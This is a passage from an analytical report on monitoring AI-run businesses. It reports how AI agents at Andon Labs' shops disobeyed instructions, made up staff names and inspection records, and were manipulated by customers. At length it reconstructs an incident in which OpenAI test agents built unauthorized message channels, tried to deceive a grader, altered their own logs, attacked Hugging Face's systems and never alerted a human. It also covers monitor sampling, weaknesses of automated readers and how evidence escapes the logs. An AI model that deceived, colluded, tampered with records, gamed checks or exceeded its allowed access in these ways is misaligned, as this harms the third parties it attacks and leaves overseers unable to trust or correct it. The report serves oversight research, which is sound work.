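For the second phase, Anthropic used a newer model, revised the instructions, and added tools and a supervising agent as chief executive. The business became profitable but could still be manipulated, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that nobody can say how much each change helped, because they were made together. A monitor who recommended four reforms at once would have the same trouble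 deciding which ones the company must keep.

Reporters at The Wall Street Journal showed how weak the supervising agent could be as a control. According to the newspaper's account, quoted on Hacker News, one of them gave Claudius forged papers in which the board suspended the supervising agent's power to approve decisions and halted all sales for profit. The reporters eventually got Claudius to give away its whole inventory, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). A human manager might also fall for a forged document, but could phone a director to check.

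### The argument that automated firms are easier to oversee

In an essay quoted by Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects companies in which every worker and manager is an AI to coordinate much better than human ones. He argues that most forecasts focus on how clever a single AI will be and overlook what AIs can do collectively. Because they are digital, they can be "copied, distilled, merged, scaled, and evolved."

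Patel's point is about performance, but it suggests two reasons such a firm might also be easier to oversee. The first is that agents have no jobs or savings to protect, so principals should have fewer conflicts with them than with employees, who have their own interests, as the deleted files at Volkswagen showed. The second is that agents work by producing text and calling software tools, and a computer can store all of it. An overseer could then read why an agent made a decision instead of asking someone to remember. Andon Labs' founders rely on this second reason. In a post quoted by Observer, they say they want to run such businesses before others do "while monitoring every interaction, analyzing the traces."

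Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) provides the best evidence on both points. It covers seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, which had more than 500 users and over $14,000 in sales. The agents running them used six different AI models and chose the stock, prices and suppliers.

The report is partly encouraging about conflicts. In one deployment, two agents ran daily operations for months under a third that acted as chief executive, and Andon Labs saw no case of an operations agent overruling or sidestepping its superior. No agent refused maintenance or a shutdown.

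But the agents were too eager to please customers. They gave discounts after being explicitly told not to. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000, then let him pay the $1,000 out of that credit. During a "happy hour" when everything cost a dollar, including a Tesla Cybertruck, an agent took orders that would have cost about $493,000 to fill and brought in $40 of revenue. Another set up its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. None of the agents stood to gain personally, but their principals still could not count on their loyalty, because the agents tended to serve whoever was talking to them.

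An ordinary shop would probably see fewer such failures, because many of these customers worked at AI companies and, on most days, several of them tried to trick each agent. The models also date from 2025. Mona's emails in 2026 suggest that newer models still disregard instructions, though perhaps less often.

The report shows how much a monitor could gain from reading an agent's records. Someone from Andon Labs asked one agent who made sure its prices were fair, and it described a pricing team with a compliance officer. When he asked for names, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it had none, then made up four. Thompson could ask a Volkswagen engineer what he had been thinking when he wrote a false statement, but he could not read the engineer's thoughts. An agent's written reasoning may not reflect everything that drives its answers, but in this case it showed that the agent knew it had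 no names to give.

The same agents could also give a monitor fabricated records. When asked for the latest monthly safety inspection report, which did not exist, one agent supplied an inspection date, a list of findings and a link to a document. It also claimed to have emailed a copy. A monitor who asks an AI-run firm for its compliance documents would have to check when each file was created and whether the inspection took place.

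### Who reads it all?

Even with seven vending machines, staff at Andon Labs could not read all of the agents' reasoning, tool calls and messages to each other, though they could follow almost every conversation with customers. The company therefore has other AI models do much of the reading. Some check for obvious misconduct as it happens. To save money, Andon Labs gives them only a short stretch of messages at a time, overlapping the stretches so that related messages stay together. These models often cannot determine whether an agent is being truthful, because the evidence lies outside that stretch. From time to time, Andon Labs also gives a reasoning model the full history in longer overlapping pieces. It has not published how often either method misses misconduct or raises a false alarm.

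A monitor would have to choose between reading a sample carefully and having software read everything less reliably. The example below uses invented numbers to show the advantages of each.

#### Reading a sample

Suppose an agent takes 2,000 actions a day, or 60,000 in a 30-day month, and 0.5 percent of them are breaches of the rules. The monitor picks actions at random and always recognizes a breach. Each action then has a 0.995 chance of being clean, and the chance that *n* actions are all clean is 0.995 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95 percent chance of catching at least one breach, that figure must fall to 0.05 or less:

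0.995ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.995 ≈ 597.6

The monitor must therefore read 598 actions, about 1 percent of the month's total. A small team could manage that.

The chance that the sample includes a breach depends heavily on the breach rate. At 0.5 percent, the month contains 300 breaches, and the sample will include about three on average. If only 30 of the 60,000 actions are breaches, a rate of 0.05 percent, the same sample has about a 26 percent chance of including one. The monitor would then need to read nearly 6,000 actions to get back to a 95 percent chance. A sample of 598 has a 1 percent chance of including any one particular grave act.

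#### Reading everything

Suppose an automated reader checks all 60,000 actions, of which 30 are breaches. It catches 90 percent of the breaches and wrongly flags 1 percent of the other actions.

| | Breaches | Other actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 27 | 600 | 627 |
| Not flagged | 3 | 59,370 | 59,373 |
| Total | 30 | 59,970 | 60,000 |

The monitor receives 627 flags, of which 27, or about 4 percent, are real. Most are false because the reader's 1 percent error rate applies to almost 60,000 innocent actions. If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, the month's flags take about 52 hours. That is practical for one agent but much less so for a hundred.

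The reader finds far more breaches than the sample does, but the monitor has to know the reader's error rates, and the three missed breaches are hard to find. The monitor would have to read about 37,500 of the unflagged actions to have a 95 percent chance of finding even one of them. Planting known breaches in a copy of the records and counting how many the reader flags would take less work, but it tests only the kinds of breach the monitor has thought of. A reader that does not classify impersonation as misconduct could pass every one of Mona's emails, so its misses might all be of one serious kind.

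In both calculations, each action also counts as either a breach or not, but some misconduct consists of many actions that look innocent alone. If an agent splits a large order to avoid needing a second quotation, each small order is within the rules. In Luna's case, each unpunished late arrival looks trivial until someone compares the attendance record with the handbook. A monitor should therefore read some matters from beginning to end, such as all dealings with one supplier or one employee's file from hiring to dismissal.

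### What never reaches the record

Neither a random sample nor a full reading by the automated reader can find an event that is missing from the log's 60,000 entries, however large the sample or accurate the reader. Replay, in which an investigator runs a model again from a recorded situation, has the same limit.

An agent's failure to act may leave no record. Luna let an employee's lateness pass eleven times because it had lost track of the rule. No one has reported that it decided each time to excuse the employee. A monitor could discover these lapses only by comparing Luna's warnings with separate evidence of when the employee arrived.

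Some models also reason internally and output only their tool calls. Andon Labs instructs these models to summarize their reasoning, but acknowledges that a more capable model could realize that people read the summary and omit its real motives. It also gives its agents a place for private notes, tells them that nobody else can see the notes, and then reads them. This may catch an unguarded remark, but Andon Labs has described the practice publicly, so it cannot be sure that future models will believe the notes are private.

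People can also keep things out of the log by talking to each other. At the San Francisco shop, Luna at first scheduled too few staff for the weekend rush, and the decision changed after a discussion with the team. If part of such a discussion happens in person, the log may show the new schedule without the reason for it. The owners can also agree among themselves on what to tell the agent. Agents or people with access can also alter a log that was once complete, a problem that arose in the Hugging Face incident.

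### The people who could still talk

A monitor can fill some of these gaps by asking people. All of these businesses still depend on humans outside the software, and several of the failures described above became known because a person noticed them.

The hired staff see what happens in the shop. Stockholm's baristas knew that the kitchen had no stove, which Mona's purchase records alone would not have shown. They could also report that Mona often messaged them outside working hours, and that the café had no sandwiches on some days because Mona had not ordered bread, as PC Gamer recounts. In San Francisco, Luna's other workers described having an AI manager as "nauseating and disgusting," according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. Staff may know little about why an agent made a decision, but they can tell a monitor where to look in the log.

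Staff might also have reason to be careful, because Luna can watch them on the security cameras. Moneywise reports that Luna changed the staff handbook after it saw an employee using a phone during a quiet period. A monitor should meet staff away from the shop and should not arrange interviews through the agent or on a messaging service the agent can read. Andon Labs employs the workers itself and says that nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. In a firm without that protection, the agent under review could cut the shifts of an employee who spoke to the monitor.

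Suppliers, officials and job applicants hold records that the firm cannot edit. The Stockholm licensing office has its own copies of Mona's emails, and the bakeries have the bread orders. An applicant can say whether Luna disclosed that it was an AI. Monitors of human companies already seek out suppliers, but outside records matter more when the firm's own agents can generate a convincing inspection report in seconds.

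Customers can report times when an agent did nothing. In June 2026, two staff members of a Boston hospital's digital psychiatry division tried to buy mugs at the San Francisco shop. Luna was offline, and nobody had authorized the human employee to take payment. The customers spent about two weeks exchanging emails and received payment links that did not work, and the mugs they finally got were broken. The Next Web describes the episode from the customers' side, whereas Luna's log might show a few delayed replies and a completed sale.

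The owners' engineers know the most. They write the agent's instructions, choose its tools, decide how long to keep records and know when they changed the model. They can also explain faults that have little to do with the agent's judgement. At one vending machine, Andon Labs' software identified Slack users to the agent only by their display names. Customers copied an employee's profile and persuaded the agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went out, because a person still had to approve purchases. The sale would look foolish to a monitor reading the agent's messages, but an engineer could point to the missing identity check. Engineers are the closest counterpart to the developers at Volkswagen, and they have similar reasons to keep quiet, since the company under review pays them. Other facts about the model may be available only from its provider, which need not be a party to the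 settlement.

The human approver in the MacBook case served as a control and would have made a good witness. Human review also stopped an agent's email asking the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to license algorithms to a vending machine business. Andon Labs planned to keep people in charge of high-stakes steps until its systems were robust enough. Yet Y Combinator's *Andon Labs* page calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage," and co-founder Lukas Petersson has said that he wants to automate every part of an organization. Approvers may become careless when almost everything they see is fine, but as owners remove people from the process, a monitor will have fewer people to interview and longer agent logs to read.

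## The Hugging Face incident: outsiders reconstruct what 1,200 agents did

In the summer of 2026, three outside researchers had to reconstruct events on a far larger scale than those at a shop, using long logs and a few interviews. About 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had set up their own means of communication without permission, and about 700 of them had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe the reconstruction in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, 26 August.

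Almost everything the researchers could learn about the agents came from records, a problem that a monitor of an AI-run organization would also face. Their work was not a monitorship, however, because no court or prosecutor appointed them.

### What the agents did

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a "flag," a piece of data that proves it got in. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough budget to work for days. It meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. It had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure the models' full ability.

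Many of the tasks were impossible. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other.

Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. They all installed software from the same internal package store, and some discovered that they could leave messages for each other there. On the evening of 8 July one agent used the store to ask for help, and others soon answered. By 13 July the agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way.

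Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They thought they couldn't use it because a grader would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had not exploited the specified flaw. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to deceive this grader, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, and an agent could have scored full marks by submitting the flag.

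The attack on Hugging Face grew out of this effort. On 10 July an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet, and the next day agents broke into the company's systems, mostly hoping to learn how the grader worked. By OpenAI's account, they ran commands on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, which Wijk and colleagues call HPIM, for "highly-persistent internal model." The others ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

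### Six days on OpenAI's premises

On 29 July the researchers and OpenAI agreed on seven questions. Six concerned the agents: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test itself had contributed. The inquiry covered 26 June to 13 July.

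A monitor's mandate is also limited, but it focuses on the risk that the misconduct will happen again. The agreement with OpenAI left out most topics relevant to that risk, including how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked and what the company planned to change.

The researchers expected to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts and a partial copy of the message board. When they asked for more, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full copy of the board, which arrived late on the last day. The copy had about 1.2 million entries, but most were fragments of files that agents had split up to send. The entries came to roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files once reassembled.

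On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the researchers tested whether their transcripts covered the attack. They picked 100 messages from the board at random, found that 15 concerned Hugging Face, and searched the transcripts for the agents that had written them. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30 percent of agent activity. OpenAI's staff had assembled the transcripts by searching for signs of the break-in, so the researchers had been studying a selection made by the company under investigation.

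The researchers wrote in their draft that they might have missed important events. OpenAI then invited them back for 15 and 16 August and supplied 1,196 transcripts, one for every ExploitGym run by either model between 7 and 13 July that mentioned the location of the board. The researchers then had about 1,300 transcripts, including the earlier ones, all with the agents' chains of thought.

During the three visits, the researchers also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. Thompson had interviewed people at Volkswagen partly to learn what they had done and why. The OpenAI staff had not carried out the attack, so they were useful as witnesses mainly for their impressions of the agents and their explanations of how the company had built the datasets.

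The outsiders had no access to HPIM itself. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The outsiders therefore could not use replay to test an explanation of what an agent had done. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for data and rely on staff to find it.

### Testing the records for gaps

Wijk and colleagues repeated their test with the larger set. They drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and had AI agents search every transcript for when an agent wrote each one. The search found the exact action for 93 messages. For six more, it identified the agent but not the action, and one message remained unexplained.

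The researchers concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95 percent of the activity on the board. The transcripts contained only a bit over 90 percent of that activity, because many had pieces missing. These are estimates from a small sample, and a single miss in 100 is compatible with a true figure as low as about 95 percent.

The method works because the board and the transcripts are separate records of the same events, like a company's ledger and the bank statements an accountant checks it against. A monitor given only transcripts could not tell how many other transcripts existed, but a message on the board whose author appears in none of them shows that some are missing. This check is weaker than the accountant's because both records came from OpenAI, whereas bank statements come from a third party.

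The test also covers only what agents posted on the main board. They had other channels, including at least one earlier board, an outside file-sharing service and datasets on Hugging Face. OpenAI estimates that the main board carried at least 95 percent of the unauthorized communication that passed through the package store. The researchers' own searches suggested that little relevant communication took place elsewhere, but the researchers had no full copy of the other channels.

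The researchers had almost no evidence from the first part of the agreed period because OpenAI had rebuilt the package store on 6 July, which erased an earlier message board. They saw one transcript from before that date, and OpenAI assured them that they were missing no critical steps. Their independent evidence therefore covers about the last week of the 18-day period.

### Why the agents joined in

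The chains of thought let the researchers study the agents' motives. They had GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. It found that 97 had shown interest in the grader or its code, 89 in finding solutions or other agents' past attempts, and 21 in helping their peers. An agent could have several motives, but when GPT-5.6 Sol had to choose a main one for each, it picked the grader for about 60 agents and solutions or past attempts for about 30.

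This differs from OpenAI's account, which presents the attack as an attempt to find or steal answers. OpenAI could remove that temptation by keeping solutions off the internet, but this would have helped less if the agents wanted to fool a grader. In that case, telling them plainly how the test was scored might have helped more. The evidence slightly favors the outsiders' reading, but many agents had both motives, a search for past attempts could serve either one, and the researchers did not have time to check the model's labels.

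The transcripts are clearer on whether the agents knew they were exceeding their task. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside the scope of the test. One noted this and added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another recognized the activity as malicious and did not take part. The agent that had found the credentials later vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner from a hacked account, because it considered this social engineering (manipulating people to get access). Such concerns rarely changed what the agents did, and no agent alerted a human.

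A monitor has some reason to think this written reasoning was candid, though it may be incomplete. The agents took great care over how their actions would look to the grader but showed little interest in disguising their thoughts. Wijk and colleagues searched for agents planning to manipulate their chains of thought and found none. They are not sure why, but suggest it may be connected with OpenAI's efforts not to train on chains of thought, which have given models little reason to learn to disguise them. A later model might behave differently, particularly if its training data includes the two published reports on this incident.

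### Missing times and altered entries

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no timestamps for the actions in between. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps in the time available. The researchers therefore looked for points where an agent happened to see the current time, for example in a website's reply, and estimated when the actions between those points took place.

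To check the method, they hid one known time after another and predicted it from its neighbors. Over about 139,000 trials, half of the predictions were within about 12 seconds of the true time and 99.8 percent were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours. These trials overstate the method's accuracy because they took place where known times lay close together, and the estimates are less accurate near the beginning and end of a run. OpenAI also supplied exact times for 20 actions, and the estimates for these were accurate to within a few minutes. That is accurate enough to describe the course of a day, but it may not be enough to establish which of two agents had an idea first.

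Gaps in the transcripts were harder to repair. Some transcripts broke off early. The agents' computing environments also sometimes reset, which wiped the recent part of the record and returned the agent to an earlier state. Two of the 100 traced messages came from an agent that had lost work this way, and in its reasoning it puzzled over messages it had written but did not remember. Even an honest agent in that position could not have told a monitor what it had done.

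At least 96 transcripts, about 7 percent, contained entries that agents had altered so that the record no longer matched what they had run. At least 20 percent of the agents showed a clear interest in such tampering, and an earlier estimate with looser criteria was about 50 percent. The alterations the researchers found were small experiments and easy to recognize. The agents aimed to mislead the automated grader, and only rarely and weakly considered how to avoid detection by people.

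Wijk and colleagues accept that better forgeries could have gone unnoticed, because successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript. They argue, however, that the agents would have had to progress from crude tests to perfect forgeries, and that some intermediate attempts should then have turned up. No such attempts were found. The argument is reasonable for these agents, which developed their methods in public on the board. It would be weaker for an agent that already knew how to falsify a record before the monitor arrived.

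A similar doubt applies to the board. Agents tried to edit or delete messages, and the researchers saw no attempt succeed. But OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents had gained much greater control of the system that stored it. The researchers had no transcripts from that day. They think it unlikely that agents changed the board in any important way, partly because they had little reason to.

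The two reports seem to conflict on log tampering. OpenAI writes that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see, but Wijk and colleagues found altered entries in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true if OpenAI was referring to other runs or a different set of logs, but OpenAI does not say which runs or logs it meant. A monitor would have to settle that before relying on any log, ideally by keeping a copy on a system the agents cannot reach.

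### AI analysts reading AI records

Three people could not have read all 1,300 transcripts. Many ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments in which models process text. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, or about 1.5 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 100 hours for each one. Reading all of them would take 130,000 hours, or about 65 years of full-time work. OpenAI let the researchers process up to 400 million tokens a minute, and at that speed a model could in principle process the same text in under seven minutes.

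Wijk and colleagues therefore gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed further agents. The analysis included twelve searches across all the transcripts, each for one kind of behavior, such as deceiving humans or helping peers. Other agents read the most striking results and wrote them up. The investigation used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free.

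The AI analysts made mistakes that the researchers did not catch for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a chart. Another reported made-up differences between two sets of transcripts. A general search for deception missed the altered entries, which the researchers found only on their third visit, when they followed up some earlier results and searched specifically for tampering. Even that search missed alterations by the agent that had founded the board.

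The AI analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case an agent used stolen credentials to propose malicious changes to Hugging Face's private code, with a description that made them look like a routine test. The AI analyst's account did not make clear that this was deceptive. When the researchers asked another AI analyst to review the episode, it said the first account might have been too harsh, since the agent had obtained approval from the message board. That approval came from other agents taking part in the intrusion, who had no authority to give it.

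GPT-5.6 Sol was an awkward choice of analyst because it had taken part in the attack. The researchers saw no sign that it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents helping each other might encourage it to do the same. They tried to check its work by hand, but their AI analysts produced well over a thousand pages, often hard to follow. The researchers never had time to read much of the output from several searches, including those on team structure and on evading security.

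A monitor should still use AI analysts, because without them nearly all of the transcripts would have gone unread. But it could run the same search with a model from another company and examine the cases on which the two models disagree. If the organization refuses to send confidential records to a competitor, the monitor could run a model with openly available weights on the organization's own premises, although that model might be less capable. The monitor should also budget for people to read the analysts' reports, since three researchers with six days could commission far more analysis than they could check.

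### Three hours, three days, five days

The agents organized themselves quickly. In the board's first three hours, 53 agents posted 1,188 messages, not counting files. After six hours there were 76 agents and 1,953 messages. About ten hours after the board began, its founder was running low on budget and handed its notes to a newly arrived agent with the same task and far more time left. That agent later coordinated hundreds of others.

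The attack developed even faster. Early on 11 July an agent found a way to extract private data from Hugging Face's servers, and others copied the method. About a fifth of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face at the time. By the afternoon nearly all of them were, about 700 in total, and the attack accounted for roughly 60 percent of the messages and files. OpenAI reports that the agents went from running commands in a single server process to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

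Activity fell sharply at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that the AI analysts had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these agents' runs, but do not know what it was. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on 13 July. The decline is therefore not evidence that the group would have stopped by itself.

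By that point, about five days had passed since the board's first message. Volkswagen's monitor had 60 days to submit a work plan. A monitor on that timetable would have arrived long after the agents had formed an organization, changed its purpose, attacked another company and mostly stopped running. The records would still be worth studying, as the researchers showed, but protecting Hugging Face would have required someone to watch the agents as they worked and have the authority to stop them.

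### The warnings OpenAI already had

OpenAI's staff and security tools had noticed signs of trouble well before July. The dates in the table come from the company's report.

| Date in 2026 | What people or tools noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The report mentions no response |
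| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network, and responders traced this to ExploitGym and an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | The package store failed under the agents' traffic, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | Staff took the store offline, rebuilt it and added protections, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
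| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual activity connected with the store | Staff began stopping the ExploitGym runs that day and connected the agents with the Hugging Face attack on 20 July |

The first of these warnings came more than six weeks before the break-in, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before it. OpenAI had weeks to act before 11 July, when a person might have had a few hours, so the agents' speed explains only part of the failure.

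The information also didn't reach everyone who needed it within OpenAI. Responders knew on 27 June that agents were using the package store as a message board, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were unaware of the board and of the significance of the agents' communication. Those leaders repaired the flaw that had given agents control of the store, but the agents were writing to each other again by 8 July. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

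OpenAI now has AI models that read agents' chains of thought and alert staff to dangerous behavior. It claims that this system would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in. The claim is plausible because the agents discussed their plans openly, but OpenAI made it after studying the incident in detail. An earlier page would not have been enough, because a tool did raise an alert on 27 June and the run continued. To address that weakness, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

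A corporate monitor would naturally start with the decision of 27 June and ask who made it, what they knew, and whether they would have felt able to stop an important test. These are ordinary questions about a human organization, and the monitor could ask people who still work at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues could not pursue them because their agreement did not cover OpenAI's handling of the incident.

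### Did the agents have a culture?

If culture means norms in Gallo and colleagues' sense, the agents on the board developed a good deal of it in less than a week.

The agents adopted shared ways of marking questions, answers and urgent alerts. They told each other to wait while another agent was using a shared resource, recognized particular agents as the owners of a job and allowed vetoes. When an agent responsible for an important file stopped answering, a teammate looked up how the group had handled a similar case, announced a countdown and took over only after nobody objected. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing their messages cryptographically, and 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages by the end of 13 July.

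The agents also divided labor. While the founder's successor was active, it sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and many recipients passed parts of the work on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to this coordinator.

The group also put pressure on its members. Some experiments would probably ruin the chances of the agent that ran them, so coordinators appointed recruiters to find volunteers, preferably agents with little budget left. Agents called a colleague "poisoned" if it had already seen its flag in a way they thought the grader would punish, and recruiters argued that a poisoned agent had nothing to lose. One agent agreed to run such an experiment and then tried to delay. A recruiter told it the results would save hundreds of others and asked it to honor its commitment. The agent weighed its reluctance against fairness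 to the group and decided to go ahead. Wijk and colleagues did not confirm whether it ran the experiment.

The board served as a shared record that let agents learn from what happened to another agent. Early on, one agent took a serious risk at another's urging and never reported back. Within about ten minutes, others had posted warnings against repeating the attempt, and the group became more cautious.

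Wijk and colleagues give reasons to be careful with this picture. The rules often failed. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for a veto before it went ahead, and another acted on a signed message without checking the signature. Their AI analysts may also have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated. Some apparent customs may just be copies of one model reacting alike. Setting up a personal mailbox, for instance, seems to have begun twice independently, about five hours apart. The practice then spread by imitation. One agent examined another's mailbox seven minutes after it appeared and decided in its reasoning to follow the new convention.

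If agents can have norms, a monitor needs to know where those norms are stored. Some were on the board, which a later group of agents found after 13 July, adopting the practice of signing messages. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the package store and used it to regain administrator control. Principals can erase what agents leave for later ones, which no company can do with its employees' memories.

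OpenAI erased the earlier board on 6 July, and a new one appeared two days later. The company's explanation is that training had taught the models to cooperate through an official tool and that, in rare cases, some had also learned during training to improvise their own channels and benefited from it. HPIM had trained during a period when an unauthorized board was available. In one training run that contributed to HPIM, the overall rate of unauthorized communication stayed about the same, but the more serious kinds rose sharply.

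To change the norms of such a group, a monitor would therefore have to address both the shared records and the model's training. The people in charge of an AI-run organization can clear the records themselves, but unless they also train the model, they would need the model provider to change its training.

### How independent was the investigation?

The researchers were not independent of OpenAI by Morford's standard for monitors. The company negotiated the questions, set the dates and held all the data. It could remove any non-public information from the published report except the general terms of the engagement. It allowed thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while the researchers' private version had more than a hundred. It also withheld some details of how it had trained and used HPIM. The researchers changed the structure, emphasis and tone of some passages in response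 to OpenAI's comments on drafts. If OpenAI had disliked the result, it could have declined to invite outsiders after the next incident.

The researchers took no payment apart from the computing credits, but they acknowledge feeling pressure because METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew that a damaging report might discourage other companies from letting investigators in, and they write that this affected "judgment calls we made while navigating the drafting, editing and redaction process." A court-appointed monitor has less reason to make such calls, because the company under review cannot choose to do without one.

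METR argues that the exercise produced knowledge nobody outside OpenAI would otherwise have had. OpenAI admitted the researchers while its own inquiry was still under way, gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, answered their questions and twice extended their stay. The researchers stand by their substantive claims. They also negotiated the right to open the report with a statement that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Volkswagen likewise had to disclose what it was withholding from Thompson, but he could take a dispute to prosecutors, who saw his full reports, while the researchers could take theirs only to the public, which saw the version OpenAI had cleared.

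That still gave them some leverage. When OpenAI preferred to proceed with about 285 transcripts, the researchers agreed on the condition that they could describe how incomplete the set was. The prospect of their publishing that limitation may have helped bring about the third visit, which led to the discovery of the altered entries. The finished report also differs from OpenAI's account of the agents' motives, which would be surprising if the company had controlled the report's conclusions.

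The defense is persuasive about the agents' conduct, because the researchers tested whether their evidence was complete, published the weaknesses of their methods and reported much that embarrassed OpenAI. The defense does not cover the company's own conduct. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but CrowdStrike was assisting the company's lawyers, a role that a monitor may not take under Morford's rules. The public account of why the run continued after 27 June still comes from OpenAI.

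## Would AI agents tell a monitor the truth?

Organizations most often discover fraud because somebody tells them. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, surveys its members every two years about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips exposed 43 percent of these frauds. Internal audit came next with 15 percent, followed by management review with 13 percent. Automated monitoring of transactions and data exposed 3 percent, external audit 2 percent, and confessions by the fraudster only 1 percent.

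Employees supplied 55 percent of the tips, customers 21 percent and vendors 11 percent, while 14 percent were anonymous. Since tips exposed 43 percent of all the frauds, employee tips exposed about 24 percent (0.43 × 0.55). A company without human staff would lose that source, although its customers and vendors could still complain.

These figures are only a rough guide to what a monitor would lose. They leave out undiscovered frauds and cover only occupational fraud, in which people misuse an employer's resources to enrich themselves. Volkswagen's fraud was meant to benefit the company, and colleagues may be slower to report fraud that helps pay their wages.

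Tips are also slow. In ACFE's data, frauds exposed by a tip had typically lasted 12 months, compared with six months for those exposed by surveillance or monitoring. Software that reads agents' transcripts might likewise find fewer problems than informants do, but sooner. Formal channels for tips, such as hotlines and web forms, seem to help. Frauds typically lasted 11 months in organizations with such a channel and 17 months in those without one, though organizations with a hotline probably have other good controls too.

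People can also report misconduct that an AI agent carries out, if they see it. *Whistleblowers can contain the unethical externalities of human-AI delegation* (Purcell, Köbis and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment on reporting dice rolls. One participant, the principal, told a human or an AI agent how far to put profit ahead of accuracy, and a false report could cost a charity money. Another 300 participants, the observers, could pay to flag the instruction. A flag cancelled the principal's gain in the charity's favor. Principals made more unethical requests of AI agents than of human ones. Observers were more likely to flag the worse requests, whoever received them, and their flags fully offset the extra harm from using AI. But the observers knew what the principal had asked for, whereas very few people in an AI-run organization might see an agent's instructions.

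### Why people talk

People become informants for various reasons. An accountant may report false invoices because she thinks fraud is wrong, because her manager passed her over for promotion, or because she expects to take the blame when the auditors arrive. Under some laws, the government also pays informants a share of the money it recovers.

Legal protection makes it less risky to speak. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, note that whistleblower protections have existed in US federal law and many states for decades, but their effectiveness varies widely. According to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), most existing protections cover an organization's employees. An AI agent is not an employee, so these laws would not stop its operator from shutting it down or retraining it after it reported something. They might still protect an engineer who passed on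 the agent's report.

Most of these motives have no obvious counterpart in an AI agent, which has no pay or career to protect. Training can give a model a tendency to object to wrongdoing, which would have to take the place of a conscience. The lack of personal interests also removes some reasons to lie. Fear of blame leads some employees to talk, but it led some at Volkswagen to delete files. An agent can still have something like a motive to conceal if its training has rewarded it for appearing to succeed. The agents on OpenAI's message board spent days trying to deceive a grader.

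A monitor who uses AI to sort tips from people should also know that models may judge informants' motives more generously than people do. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026), models read a whistleblowing scenario that researchers had already given to people, and rated how far the whistleblower acted out of duty, concern for others, self-interest or rivalry. All four recent Claude models tested rated concern for others 0.59 to 1.59 points higher than people did, and rated self-interest and rivalry lower. Five models from other developers showed the same pattern. A model like this might take a resentful employee's complaint too much at face value. The complaint could still be true, but the monitor would want to know about the grudge before deciding how much to rely on details that nobody else can confirm.

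### Tests of unprompted reporting

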